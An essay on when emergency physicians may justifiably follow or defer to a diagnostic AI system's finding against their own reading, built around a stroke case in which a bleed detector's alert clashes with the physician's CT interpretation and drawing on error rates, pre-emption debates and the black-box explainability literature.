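# When clinicians may justify following a diagnostic AI system's recommendation over their own judgement

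## Following a diagnostic system against one's own judgement

A diagnostic decision support system is software that takes in patient data, such as a scan or blood results, and returns a finding or a list of possible diagnoses. Emergency departments have begun to use these systems, and sooner or later a physician will reach a different conclusion from the software's. The physician then has to decide whether acting on the software's conclusion is defensible. This is partly a question of epistemology, about when it is reasonable to rely on a source one cannot fully check, and partly one of medical statistics and negligence law.

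Suppose a physician on a night shift sees a patient who can no longer speak or lift the right arm, and whose symptoms began less than four and a half hours ago. The likely cause is an ischaemic stroke, in which a clot blocks an artery in the brain. The treatment is thrombolysis, an injection of a clot-dissolving drug. But a bleed in the brain can cause the same symptoms, and the drug could kill a patient who is bleeding, so the patient first has a CT scan of the head. The physician sees no bleeding on the scan, but the hospital's AI system flags a bleed. No radiologist is available for 40 minutes.

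Current American guidance gives this physician reasons both to heed the alert and to treat quickly. In *2026 Guideline for the Early Management of Patients With Acute Ischemic Stroke*, Prabhakaran, Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) call brain imaging essential for excluding a bleed before treatment. They also recommend treating eligible patients with disabling symptoms as fast as possible, because every minute of delay destroys brain tissue that the drug might have saved. They put the expected absolute benefit of thrombolysis at about 8%, which means that roughly eight in a hundred treated patients recover better because of the drug. If the alert is false and the physician withholds the drug, the patient may be left with a lasting disability that treatment could have prevented.

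Now swap the readings. In the mirror case the physician suspects a bleed and the AI reports none, so acting on the system's output means giving the drug. The two cases look symmetrical, and they aren't quite. A physician who holds the drug because of an alert can still give it later, at a price, if the radiologist clears the scan. A physician who gives tenecteplase, one of the two standard drugs, pushes in the whole dose within five to ten seconds and cannot take it back. (The other standard drug, alteplase, runs in over an hour, so the physician can at least stop the infusion.)

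Such disagreements occur in practice. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial bleed detector for three months alongside the on-call radiology residents (doctors training as radiologists) at Geneva University Hospitals, and hid its results from them. The residents missed 12 bleeds, and the software flagged six of those. It also raised about a hundred false alarms. Pedrini and colleagues list the harm in the stroke case, where a patient with a blocked artery never gets the drug, among those a false alarm can cause.

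### What the systems put in front of the physician

Image detectors such as the bleed detector differ a good deal in what they show. *Artificial intelligence-assisted reader evaluation in acute CT head interpretation (AI-REACT)* (Novak, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested one on British emergency clinicians and radiologists. That detector gives a summary of every abnormality it finds, then shows the relevant slices of the scan with the suspect areas highlighted. If it finds nothing, it displays a message saying that. *Diagnostic performance and confidence of an optimized deep-learning algorithm for the detection* (Tombach, Krompaß and colleagues, 2026) studied a prototype that also attaches a confidence score to its result.

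Other products do much less. The US regulator of medical devices, the FDA (2026), cleared a detector of brain infarcts (areas of tissue killed by a blocked artery) that only moves suspicious scans up the queue for reading. It does not point to any part of the image, and its results are not meant for use "on a standalone basis for clinical decision making". The same document reproduces the authorised wording for a bleed detector called Rapid NCCT Stroke, which sends a notification with a small preview image. It is neither a primary diagnostic device nor a rule-out device, and the wording describes its detection as reliable for bleeds of 0.4 millilitres or more. In the mirror case, "the AI reports no bleed" may mean only that a product of this type sent no notification, and the intended use (the purpose, patients and users for which the regulator has authorised the device) does not allow a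 physician to treat the lack of a notification as a clean scan.

A physician in urgent care will also encounter other types of system. ECG readers take the electrical tracing of the heart and print a suggested interpretation, such as a heart attack in progress. Deterioration alerts track vital signs and laboratory results and fire when a risk score crosses a set threshold. Many don't name a disease, so the physician learns that the patient may be getting worse but has to work out why. Large language models take a written description of the case and return a list of possible diagnoses, usually with reasons.

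Most of these outputs are findings or probabilities, not instructions. A bleed detector reports only suspected blood; the decision to withhold the drug follows from the medical rule that blood rules it out. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) builds its main example around an imaginary system that does recommend treatment. The patient is 75, with a small clot in the lung and a history of gastrointestinal bleeding. The system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while an experienced clinician prefers to give nothing and watch closely. The clinician could accept every fact about the patient behind the system's recommendation and still disagree with it. In the stroke case, the disagreement is over whether there is blood on the scan, which a radiologist can probably settle.

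### Following, deferring and agreeing

Pozzi and colleagues sort the existing proposals for handling disagreements between a physician and a diagnostic system into three approaches: defer to the system, overrule it, or get a second human opinion. In that debate, "defer" covers both acting on the system's recommendation and believing it. A physician can do one without the other, and each needs a different justification.

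A physician follows a diagnostic system when they act on its recommendation even though their own assessment supported a different action. Their own assessment is what they had concluded from the patient and the scan before giving the system's output any weight. A physician defers to the system when they adopt its conclusion as their own belief because it came from the system.

A physician who withholds the drug while still thinking that the scan is probably clean is following the system without deferring to it. This can be rational, because giving the drug to a bleeding patient is so harmful that even a modest chance of a bleed may be reason enough to withhold it. A physician who defers now believes that the patient is bleeding, and would record a haemorrhage in the notes, call the neurosurgeon and tell the family that there is blood in the brain. Justifying deferring requires grounds for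 thinking that the system is right, whereas justifying following requires only that acting on the output has the better expected outcome, which can be true even when the system is probably wrong.

A physician who comes to agree with the system is no longer acting against their own judgement. Suppose the physician goes back to the scan, looks where the software has highlighted, and sees a thin layer of blood they missed on the first reading. The software found the bleed, but the physician is now withholding the drug because of what they can see themselves. How easily this can happen depends on the product. A highlighted slice shows the physician where to look, while a notification alone leaves them to search the whole scan again for something they have already failed to see.

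The physician can also treat the output as one more test result. A blood test with known error rates raises or lowers the physician's estimate of how likely a disease is, and an AI alert can be used to adjust the same estimate. The physician then acts on the revised estimate, which may mean following the AI and holding the drug or keeping to the original plan.

### Permitted, required, excused

The physician is permitted to follow the system if what they knew at the time gave them adequate grounds for acting on the alert. Being permitted to follow it does not mean being required to, so two careful colleagues could look at the same scan and the same alert, do opposite things, and both be able to defend their decisions.

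Requiring the physician to follow the alert is much harder to justify than permitting it, since a requirement makes it wrong to reject the alert even for a physician who has reasons for reading the scan as clean. A system can be reliable enough to justify following it without making it unjustified to ignore it. The evidence may be close enough to support either course, and the physician may have information that the software lacks, such as findings from examining the patient when a bleed detector has only the scan.

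Whether the physician is excused becomes a question only after the system turns out to have been wrong. Suppose the physician followed the system and withheld the drug, the radiologist then found no bleed, and the patient never regained the use of the arm. If the physician had good grounds for following the system, they were permitted to do so, and there is arguably nothing to excuse, because the decision was sound even though the outcome was bad. In the strict sense, a physician is excused when they lacked good grounds, and so were not permitted to follow the system, but do not deserve blame, perhaps because the hospital had overstated the detector's accuracy to its staff.

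Each of these questions also has a legal version, and its answer may differ from the moral one. The legal answer depends on the standard of care, which is the level of care the law requires of a reasonably competent physician in the circumstances.

### How often a detector is wrong

All three questions depend partly on how often the system errs, and four measures describe that. The counts below come from the Geneva study, in which Pedrini and colleagues treated the senior radiologist's final report on each scan as correct and did no further follow-up where the software's result differed.

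| | Bleed | No bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flagged a bleed | 278 | 101 | 379 |
| AI flagged nothing | 53 | 1,721 | 1,774 |
| Total | 331 | 1,822 | 2,153 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition that a reader detects: 278 of 331, or 84%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition that the reader clears: 1,721 of 1,822, or a little over 94%. (The percentages in the paper fit 102 false alarms slightly better than the 101 it itemises. Nothing turns on it.)

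Both of those measures start from the patient's true condition, but the physician at the bedside knows the system's output, not the true condition. The *false discovery rate* is the share of positive outputs that are wrong, which in Geneva was 101 of 379, or about 27%. The *false omission rate* is the share of negative outputs that are wrong, which was 53 of 1,774, or 3%. Clean scans outnumbered bleeds by more than five to one, so even a small error rate among them produced many false alarms. This is why 94% specificity does not mean that 94% of alerts are correct.

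The false discovery rate therefore depends on the mix of patients. The patient in the stroke case resembles the 761 people in Geneva whose physicians had ordered the scan for a suspected blocked artery, and only 8.9% of that group had a bleed. The published percentages imply about 64 correct alerts and 37 false ones in this group, a false discovery rate of about 37%. The detector was more sensitive in these patients than in the rest, but its alerts were more likely to be false because bleeds were less common.

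Sensitivity also varies between studies of the same product. Pedrini and colleagues compare their result with five other studies of the same software, where sensitivity ranged from 68% to 92%. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Machine and Deep Learning Methods in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* (Alexopoulos, Tan and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies of FDA-approved bleed detectors and found a sensitivity of 90.7% and a specificity of 95.8%. A physician in Geneva who relied on the pooled figure would have overestimated the local system's sensitivity. None of the four measures gives the probability that the AI is right when it disagrees with the physician, because that also depends on the physician's error rates.

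### What urgency changes

Most of this would matter less in an outpatient clinic, where the physician could repeat the scan or show it to a colleague, as the second-opinion approach recommends. At night, the colleague may not be there. Emergency clinicians typically depend on the radiologist's report before acting on a head CT, as Novak and colleagues point out, but radiology services often cannot deliver it in time. Staffing varies, though. The Geneva department has a radiology resident on site around the clock, so a physician there would not face the stroke case in this form.

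Waiting can also harm the patient, and the stroke guideline gives some idea of how much weight that deserves. Prabhakaran and colleagues advise against delaying the drug for clotting test results unless there is some reason to expect an abnormal one. They would accept an MRI scan to check for microbleeds, tiny traces of earlier bleeding, only if it delayed treatment by no more than ten minutes. The wait for the radiologist is four times that. The comparison is limited, though, because clotting tests and microbleed scans are used to check for things that may raise the risk of the drug, while the CT scan is done to rule out a fresh bleed, and the guideline does not allow skipping that to save time.

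A physician under time pressure has less time to check, but still has some. The 30 readers in the study by Novak and colleagues took a little over three minutes per scan, on average, when working without AI. A second look at the whole scan would therefore take about three minutes, and a look at one highlighted area presumably less. Time pressure may justify not waiting 40 minutes for a radiologist, but it is a poor reason for the physician not to look at the scan again.

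Urgency does not always favour following the AI. If the AI flags a bleed and the physician sees none, following it means withholding the clot-dissolving drug, so the harm from delaying treatment is a reason not to follow it. If the physician suspects a bleed and the AI finds none, following it means treating at once. Time pressure then pushes the physician towards the AI's answer, even though a mistake would mean giving the drug to a bleeding patient.

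## Whether a better track record is a reason to give up one's own view

A physician who leans towards the AI's answer under time pressure may have a respectable reason for it, which is that the system has the better record. If the detector reads head scans correctly more often than the physician does, and the two disagree, it can look perverse for the physician to hold on to their own reading. Philosophers call this the track-record argument. From the physician's point of view, it goes:

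1. The system is more reliable than I am on this question.
2. If I mix my own reasons in with its verdict, I will be right less often than if I simply adopt the verdict.
3. I should aim to be right.
4. So its verdict should replace my reasons.

If the track-record argument works, the physician should give no weight to their own reading of the scan once the alert comes in. This goes further than treating a reliable system's output as evidence, which hardly anyone disputes. Philosophers call this stronger view *pre-emption*. It holds that an authority's verdict replaces one's own reasons, so that one no longer weighs them. An *epistemic authority* is a source substantially better placed than oneself to find the truth in some domain.

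### From governments to diagnostic software

The argument comes from political philosophy, where the legal philosopher Joseph Raz wanted to explain when people should obey an authority such as a government. Keren, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief*, quotes Raz's answer, the "normal justification thesis". Roughly, one person has authority over another if the second person will better satisfy the reasons that already apply to them by obeying than by acting on those reasons directly.

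Zagzebski (2014) applies this to belief in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics*. Suppose someone conscientiously judges that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what an expert believes than by working the matter out themselves. The expert's belief then gives them a reason that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p", where p is the claim at issue.

Keren defines such a reason more precisely in a 2007 article that Pozzi and colleagues quote: an authority who states a belief gives the listener a "preemptive reason for disregarding other relevant evidence". This reason bears only on which evidence the listener should use to judge whether there is blood in the brain, not on whether there is blood.

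In the later paper, Keren also distinguishes authority from trustworthiness. Someone who believes a trustworthy speaker may reasonably stop weighing the evidence for themselves, but does nothing wrong by continuing. If the speaker is an authority, continuing is irresponsible, because the listener has a duty to let the authority's verdict replace their own weighing of the evidence. On this view, a physician would be permitted to defer to a trustworthy source but required to defer to an authority.

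In *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, Bjerring and Busch argue that practitioners are obliged to align their verdicts with those of an AI system that is more accurate, reliable and knowledgeable than they are. They start from a general practitioner who is unsure how to interpret an MRI scan and should plainly adopt the view of an expert in reading such scans. If an AI system outperforms the expert in every respect in which the expert outperforms the general practitioner, they argue, the expert should adopt the system's view for the same reason.

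They assume for the sake of argument that a system meets this description, without claiming that any current one does, and they warn readers to be cautious about early reports of AI reliability. The obligation is *prima facie*, meaning that other considerations can override it. Their examples are practical know-how that nobody can encode in software and a patient's right to refuse AI-assisted diagnosis. They mainly argue that meeting the obligation would damage shared decision-making between physician and patient.

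Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens were more cautious in 2020. As Pozzi and colleagues describe their case, a dermatologist and an algorithm classify the same skin lesion differently, with similar confidence. The dermatologist can't see how the algorithm reached its result, so it is hard to know how much weight to give it. Grote and Berens lean towards deferring to the algorithm because several expert clinicians' opinions probably went into training and validating it. But they only call this a "reasonable choice", which means that the dermatologist may defer and is much weaker than saying that she must. Their reason is also stronger for a novice than for a specialist who could have been one of those experts.

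### Better on average and better here

Being more reliable than the clinician on the question at hand is a demanding condition, and a good overall record isn't enough to meet it. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) uses the philosopher Christoph Jäger's definition of authority, in which a source is an authority for a particular person, in some domain, at some time, and relative to some goal such as gaining true beliefs.

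The same bleed detector could therefore be an authority for one doctor in a hospital and not for another. In Geneva, the software missed far more bleeds than the radiology residents did, so a resident there would have been wrong to think "the system finds more bleeds than I do." An emergency physician who rarely reads a head CT without help might be right to think so, but we can't tell from the Geneva figures, because Pozzi and colleagues are right that general claims of superiority don't automatically hold in a given clinical setting.

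The system's lead also has to be large enough to matter. Bjerring and Busch cite a system for retinal disease with an error rate of 5.5%, against 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists in the study. That makes the system "more reliable" but hardly puts it in a *substantially* better position. They add in a note that the differences shrank considerably when the clinicians could also use the patient's history and clinical notes, as they normally would.

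A track record is an average over patients and may not hold for the one the physician is treating. In Geneva, alerts were false more often in people with a suspected stroke than in the whole group. The physician needs the record for patients like this one and for readers like themselves.

### Whether weighing one's own reasons makes things worse

The philosophers Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann have an argument against giving one's own reading even a little weight when the system is more reliable than the physician for this kind of patient. Hexsel sets it out step by step in *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior*, using credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1.

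Suppose the system's output amounts to a credence of 0.90 that the patient is bleeding, and the physician has good reason to think this is more accurate than any estimate of their own. The scan looked clean to the physician, so they give that slight weight and end up at 0.85. They have now moved to an estimate they have reason to think is less accurate. That seems irrational however small the move is, so the physician should give no weight to how the scan looked to them.

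Jennifer Lackey, a critic of pre-emption, objects that a person could give their own evidence some weight and still end up believing what the authority believes. Hexsel grants this for yes-or-no belief but not for exact credences, since evidence with any weight must shift the number a little. Hexsel seems right, but the shift would make no difference in the stroke case, because a bleed risk of either 0.85 or 0.90 is far too high to give the clot-dissolving drug. Weighing the physician's own reasons leads to different treatment than replacing them only when those reasons are strong enough to move the estimated risk across the threshold between treating and withholding.

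The larger weakness is the assumption that the system's number already reflects all of the physician's evidence. Hexsel's version of pre-emption makes an exception for evidence that there is reason to believe the authority ignored. The exception covers the physician's reading, even though the software analysed the same scan, because the software's input did not include the fact that a trained reader looked at the scan and saw no blood. This fact is informative as long as the reader and the software tend to make different mistakes.

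The Geneva results show that a less reliable reader, in this case the software, can still add something. If the residents' verdict had completely replaced the software's, as the track-record argument implies it should, the six bleeds that only the software caught would have been missed. But a resident who accepted every software flag would have taken on about a hundred false alarms to catch those six. Using a less reliable source alongside a better one can therefore help or hurt, depending on how one combines them.

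Suppose a system is right on 90 of 100 scans and a physician on 80, and that their errors are independent. They will disagree on about 26 scans, and the system will be right on 18 of those and the physician on 8.

| What the physician does when they disagree | Scans right out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always keeps their own reading | 80 |
| Always adopts the system's verdict | 90 |
| Keeps their own reading half the time, at random | 85 |
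| Keeps their own reading in six cases, and is right in five of them | 94 |

Mixing the AI's recommendations with their own judgement lowers physicians' accuracy only if they can't tell their good objections from their bad ones.

A defender of pre-emption can reply that a physician who is worse than the system at judging scans may well also be worse at judging which objections to keep. If so, sorting the objections would bring back the errors that the system was supposed to remove. Hexsel makes a version of this argument against Lackey, who had suggested adopting the authority's view except when one knows, or is sure, that it is wrong. Laypeople are often sure of things that are false, and their certainty that an expert is wrong often comes from their own ignorance of the subject.

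This is a good reason not to use a feeling of certainty as the test. It is a much weaker objection to a physician who rejects an alert because of specific information the system didn't have. That physician only has to recognise that a relevant fact is missing from the system's input, which is easier than reading scans better than the system does.

### Whether being right is the only aim

The argument also assumes that the physician should aim to be right. That is hard to fault as an aim for belief, but it may not be the only one. Jäger (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding*, calls Zagzebski's position a "Hobbesian approach" and argues that it does worst when the person and the authority already agree, perhaps even for the same reasons.

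Suppose the physician sees a thin layer of blood on the scan, and the detector then flags a bleed. Under pre-emption, the physician still believes there is a bleed, but now only because the software flagged it. This improves nothing, and if the neurosurgeon asks why they think there is blood, "the software flagged it" is a worse answer than "there is a rim of it along the left side".

Hexsel's account of pre-emption softens this a little, because it lets a person keep the replaced evidence in mind as long as they don't use it to form the belief. The physician could still describe the blood over the phone. But it is still odd that they must treat their own clear view of the blood as irrelevant to whether it is there.

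Treatment decisions also involve aims other than accuracy. Pozzi and colleagues object that defenders of deference treat accuracy as nearly the whole of a clinical decision, when it is one consideration alongside the risks of each treatment and what the patient wants. In their imagined lung-clot case, the patient is afraid of blood thinners after a bad experience with them. Greater diagnostic accuracy would not help the clinician decide how much that fear should count. Accuracy matters more in the stroke case, where the question is only whether there is blood, but the two possible errors still have very different consequences.

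### What is different when the authority is a machine

Lange argues that the standard objections to pre-emption get stronger when the authority is an AI system. One objection is that an authority may have missed something the other person knows. Lange thinks an AI system's record of success encourages people to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. In the stroke case, a physician who knows that the patient takes blood thinners, which make a bleed more likely, might assume that a "no bleed" result allows for that, but it doesn't if the detector received only the scan.

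Lange also argues that an AI system's failures are harder to notice than a colleague's. A colleague who is out of their depth may hesitate, contradict themselves or give a bad reason when pressed, but an AI system usually does none of these. This fits a triage product that sends the same notification for a real bleed and for a harmless bright spot, but it fits other products less well. A confidence score like the one in Tombach and colleagues' prototype could warn clinicians of a possible error, if low scores do go with more errors.

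The third objection is that pre-emption cuts people off from the grounds of their own beliefs. Listeners can often reconstruct roughly why a human expert said something, because they share a framework with the expert. Lange points out that a doctor who gives up their own reasoning for an unexplained output loses those grounds without gaining others.

These arguments concern what AI systems are like and how people tend to respond to them, and Lange doesn't offer experiments showing how often physicians make these mistakes. If the output contains no signs of failure that help the physician tell good alerts from bad ones, they have less reason to trust any single alert, but also less basis for choosing which alerts to reject. Overriding the system on a hunch would then resemble the random policy in the table. So the lack of visible warning signs doesn't by itself favour the physician's reading,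 but it does make outside evidence more important, such as an earlier scan or a finding from the examination.

Another of Lackey's objections, which applies differently to software, concerns experts who exploit their authority. One example is an American gynaecologist who used that authority to assault thousands of patients over 30 years. When such a doctor says that their conduct is standard practice, pre-emption seems to require the patient to discard the evidence that would expose the lie. Hexsel answers that the patient has good reason to doubt that the doctor believes this, so there is no sincere expert opinion to adopt and pre-emption doesn't apply.

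When a detector gives an implausible result, the physician cannot put it down to insincerity, because there is no private opinion behind the output. The physician can discover a malfunction only by using evidence that strict pre-emption requires them to ignore, such as an alert on a scan that looks plainly normal. A workable form of pre-emption must therefore let physicians use their own reading at least to check whether the system is working.

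### Weighing the output with everything else

Lange's alternative is a *total evidence view*, on which an authority's verdict is one strong reason for a belief (a "contributory reason") that the person weighs with all the others. A physician who holds this view could put most of their confidence in the alert and still let their own reading, the patient's history and the examination raise or lower their estimate.

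The rule Lange derives from this is closer to pre-emption than one might expect. The user defers to the system by default, but withholds or revisits that deference in four kinds of circumstances, including when the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider. Hexsel's pre-emption has nearly the same exception. If the physician knows that a bright spot on the scan is an old calcium deposit, because last year's scan shows it in the same place, both rules allow the physician to count that knowledge against the alert.

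The two views are supposed to differ over evidence that the system did have, above all the physician's own reading of the same scan. The total evidence view in its general form gives that reading some weight. But under Lange's rule, the user defers unless one of the four exceptions applies, and looking at the scan and seeing nothing doesn't obviously fall under any of them. A physician who reads scans about as well as the system could perhaps appeal to the exception for disagreement with a comparably reliable authority. A less skilled physician couldn't, and for them Lange's rule and pre-emption would give the same answer.

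This may be less of a defect than it looks. Lackey (2016), in *To preempt or not to preempt*, argues that no general policy is right, so people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them. The table suggests the same. How much the physician's reading should count depends on how good a reader they are and whether their mistakes differ from the system's, neither of which we can learn from a general theory of authority.

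### The physician is not a layperson

Most philosophical writing on pre-emption is about someone who knows little about the subject, such as a patient listening to a doctor. Hexsel defines epistemic authority so that only a layperson can have one. The gap in knowledge between layperson and expert is then so wide that the layperson should assume, unless they have reason to think otherwise, that the expert has more of the evidence and understands it better.

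A physician can't make that assumption about a bleed detector, because they have training in the same field and have examined the patient. The detector is not an authority for them in Hexsel's sense, even if it reads scans better than they do. An argument designed for laypeople therefore doesn't settle whether the physician should keep their own view, and they have to compare the grounds for that view with the grounds for the detector's result.

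Pozzi and colleagues make the same comparison in their lung clot case. The system can match the patient against many similar patients. The clinician can see that the patient is stable and hear the patient describe their symptoms and past treatment. Pozzi and colleagues describe the two as "prone to different types of errors", and a disagreement may only mean that each has information the other lacks.

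Bjerring and Busch discuss this difficulty in a note. A reviewer had suggested that the obligation to rely on AI might depend on how much information a clinician has, so that a junior doctor, who may have less, would be under more pressure to accept the output than an experienced one. They find the idea interesting but set it aside because they assume that future systems will have more information than even expert clinicians. That assumption isn't safe for a detector that receives a single scan. A language model may receive much more, but it still depends on what someone typed in, and a physician in a hurry may leave out an important detail.

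But extra information only helps if it bears on the question. Suppose the physician has noticed that the stroke patient is calm, has normal blood pressure and didn't complain of a headache before losing their speech. These observations make a bleed somewhat less likely but can't exclude one, which is why the guideline requires a scan. A physician who rejects the alert on such grounds has evidence the system lacked, but may be giving that evidence far too much weight. The old scan with the calcium deposit is much stronger evidence, because it explains why the software would flag this spot when there is no fresh blood.

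### Whether software can be an authority at all

Some philosophers reject the track-record argument at the outset because they think software can't be an epistemic authority. Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, argue that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities, and that AI systems have neither. In their view, a human and an AI system working together can be both an expert and an authority, once the human has properly made the system part of their own thinking. According to the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine's *New Publication* notice on the paper, though, they allow AI a weak form of authority in certain contexts.

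Lack of accountability is another reason for doubt. Mizrahi (2025), in *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs*, argues that large language models can't be authorities because they can't take responsibility or answer for what they produce. Mizrahi is replying to Rico Hauswald's 2025 work on whether artificial systems could be authorities. Hauswald is more favourable to the idea, and Lange cites that work for the claim that some AI systems might qualify. On the functional account that Lange attributes to Hauswald, a source needs only to be in a better position to provide reliable knowledge, even if it has no beliefs and can't explain itself.

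Boisseau, in *Experts in paper, carbon and silicon*, objects to describing such systems as able to issue diagnoses or make decisions, and has also argued against comparing AI to human experts. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply that the comparison is meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not that it is an expert, and they think the claim about authority and trust survives Boisseau's objections. They add that something can be both a scientific instrument and an expert. Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, had already suggested that deep learning shares features with both, and that scientists' grounds for relying on it are of a new kind.

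A good enough bleed detector might count as an authority if authority requires only a better position for finding the truth, but not if it requires understanding or accountability. A physician can rely on the detector without settling this question, since people often rely on things that are not authorities. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) gives the example of a thief who relies on a homeowner to leave the house at nine every Monday. The thief is predicting the homeowner's behaviour from their past behaviour, not trusting them. Hatherley thinks that AI systems can be reliable in this sense without being proper objects of trust. This kind of reliability is all a physician needs to believe a thermometer over their own hand on a patient's forehead.

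Keren's work points to a deeper reason why calling the detector an authority matters so little here. A government that orders everyone to drive on the left gives drivers a new reason to do so. An authority on matters of fact can only pass on whatever good reasons it already has, and if it has none, the listener acquires a misleading reason. Wright (2016), in *Epistemic Authority, Epistemic Preemption, and the Intellectual Virtues*, likewise argues that political and epistemic authority differ too much for Raz's arguments about the first to apply to the second. Calling the detector an authority therefore adds nothing to the support its alert gives to the claim that the patient is bleeding, which comes from how reliable the detector is in cases like this one.

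A clinician may therefore follow the alert even if the dispute isn't settled, because following it doesn't require believing it. Deferring to the alert is permissible only if the evidence makes a bleed likely, but neither following nor deferring requires the system to be an authority.

The dispute matters more if physicians are required to defer to the system. If the system were a true authority in Keren's sense, it would be irresponsible for the physician to keep weighing their own evidence. Keren notes that someone who tells a person to believe on authority can't also criticise them for failing to weigh everything. The FDA's wording for the infarct detector rules out standalone use, so a physician who uses that product as authorised has to keep weighing their own evidence. If a hospital instructs its staff to withhold thrombolysis after every alert until a radiologist has read the scan,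 the staff may well have a duty to comply. But that duty comes from the hospital's power to give such instructions, and it requires staff to withhold the drug, not to believe that the patient is bleeding.

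## Whether the physician must understand how the system reached its output

Under the track-record argument, a physician would be justified in acting on an alert that nobody can explain. Most image detectors are deep neural networks, which learn from labelled scans by adjusting a huge number of internal values. Even the developers can't tell from those values why one scan triggered an alert and another didn't, so people call such a system a *black box*. If the neurosurgeon asks why the software flagged this patient, the physician may have no answer.

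Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, sets out two positions on whether clinicians must understand how a system reached its output. On the *validation view*, a clinician is justified in using a black box's output if the system has passed the kind of safety and reliability tests that drugs and devices must pass. On the *explanation view*, the clinician also needs an explanation of why the system produced this particular output. The explanation usually proposed is a heat map, which colours the parts of the scan that mattered most to the result.

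The philosopher Alex John London gave an early statement of the validation view in 2019. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question, found no consensus, and treat London as the figurehead of one side. London argues that clinicians often use treatments without knowing why they work, and that rigorous tests of whether a treatment works are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain it. For example, surgeons used to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, because a plausible theory predicted that this would stop the cancer from returning. Trials later showed the theory was wrong. London also warns that preferring a less accurate system, for whatever reason, puts patients at risk.

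Holm defends the explanation view for decisions that clinicians and patients should make together. The argument starts from Bjerring and Busch's case of a black-box system that ranks treatments for a patient with breast cancer and puts the removal of both breasts first. The patient will want to know why this is better than the alternatives, and hearing that the system is very accurate doesn't tell her. Holm grants that validated accuracy may be enough in some other cases. A stroke patient who can't speak and is losing brain tissue by the minute can take little part in a shared decision.

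Holm also argues that clinicians must be able to understand the evidence they use because they are responsible for it, and this argument does apply to the stroke case. But "understanding the evidence" could mean knowing how the software works or knowing how far to trust it, which are very different demands.

### What makes a black box reliable

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that a physician can have good grounds for trusting a system without knowing how it works internally. They rely on *computational reliabilism*, which Durán and Formanek first developed for computer simulations. On this view, a belief can be justified because it comes from a process that is usually right, whether or not the believer understands that process. In their example, hospital staff who use an algorithm to calculate chemotherapy doses are justified in trusting a dose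 because the algorithm produces trustworthy results most of the time.

This helps only if there is a way to tell which algorithms are reliable. Durán and Jongsma adopt four indicators of reliability, and the table shows how they apply to a bleed detector.

| Indicator | What it involves for a bleed detector | What a physician can check |
|---|---|---|
| Verification and validation | Comparing its outputs with scans whose correct reading is known | Published error rates, and which patients they come from |
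| Robustness analysis | Testing whether its results survive changes in the model or the images | Whether anyone has tested it on the hospital's own scanner |
| History of use | Recording successes and failures in practice | The hospital's record of false alarms and missed bleeds |
| Expert knowledge | Having specialists assess the system | What the local radiologists think of it |

None of these checks requires seeing inside the model, but a physician can hardly carry them out while a patient is waiting. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists seven questions for clinicians to ask before trusting an AI tool, including whether patients like theirs were studied and what happens when the model is wrong. Someone at the hospital has to answer these questions in advance, and another hospital's answers may not apply. Durán and Jongsma cite Watson for Oncology, a cancer treatment advice system whose reliability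 differed between a New York hospital and one in Copenhagen.

They also have an argument against looking for the justification inside the box. The tool that explains a black box is itself an algorithm. A physician who sees a heat map may believe that it shows how the detector reached its result, but that belief needs grounds too. If the grounds are that someone has tested the heat map software and found it faithful, the physician is relying on validation after all. This seems right as far as it goes. It shows that explanations can't replace testing, which leaves open whether a well-tested explanation could add something. Durán and Jongsma themselves want to count transparency as a further indicator of reliability. (In one passage they even call it necessary, which is hard to square with their claim that reliabilism doesn't require it.)

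A physician can have good grounds to trust a result and still not know what to do. Durán and Jongsma describe an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in a premature baby. Physicians who accept this result may still disagree about the safest response. Some would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for the first symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Holm, from the other side of the debate, agrees that no output can settle a treatment decision, because the decision also depends on what matters to the patient.

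Durán and Jongsma go further and say that a justified belief in the algorithm's results is necessary for acting on them. This requirement is too strong for the stroke case, where the physician can follow an alert without believing that the patient is bleeding. The physician instead needs a justified belief about how often such alerts are right.

### How far the comparison with drugs holds

The validation view relies heavily on a comparison with drugs. Physicians prescribe lithium to stabilise mood and paracetamol for pain without a full account of how either works, because trials have shown the benefit. Proponents argue that physicians should be equally free to use a black-box system if it passes equally good trials.

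A drug trial tests a stable product, since a lithium tablet contains the same compound in every hospital. But a software company can release a new version of its detector, and the old test results may not describe it. Even unchanged software receives different images from different scanners. One critic whom Blackman and Veerapen quote describes a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that surpassed specialists during development but couldn't grade many of the images taken in poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand. The Geneva software's sensitivity also varied widely between studies, although differences between the patients may partly explain this.

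A drug trial also specifies which kinds of patients it studied. Another critic argues that a doctor who prescribes lithium at least knows what the decision rests on, and can hold back if the patient is unlike the people in the trials. Blackman and Veerapen reply that a physician can do the same with a black-box system by comparing the patient with the people whose data trained it. This reply is fair if the manufacturer publishes the data.

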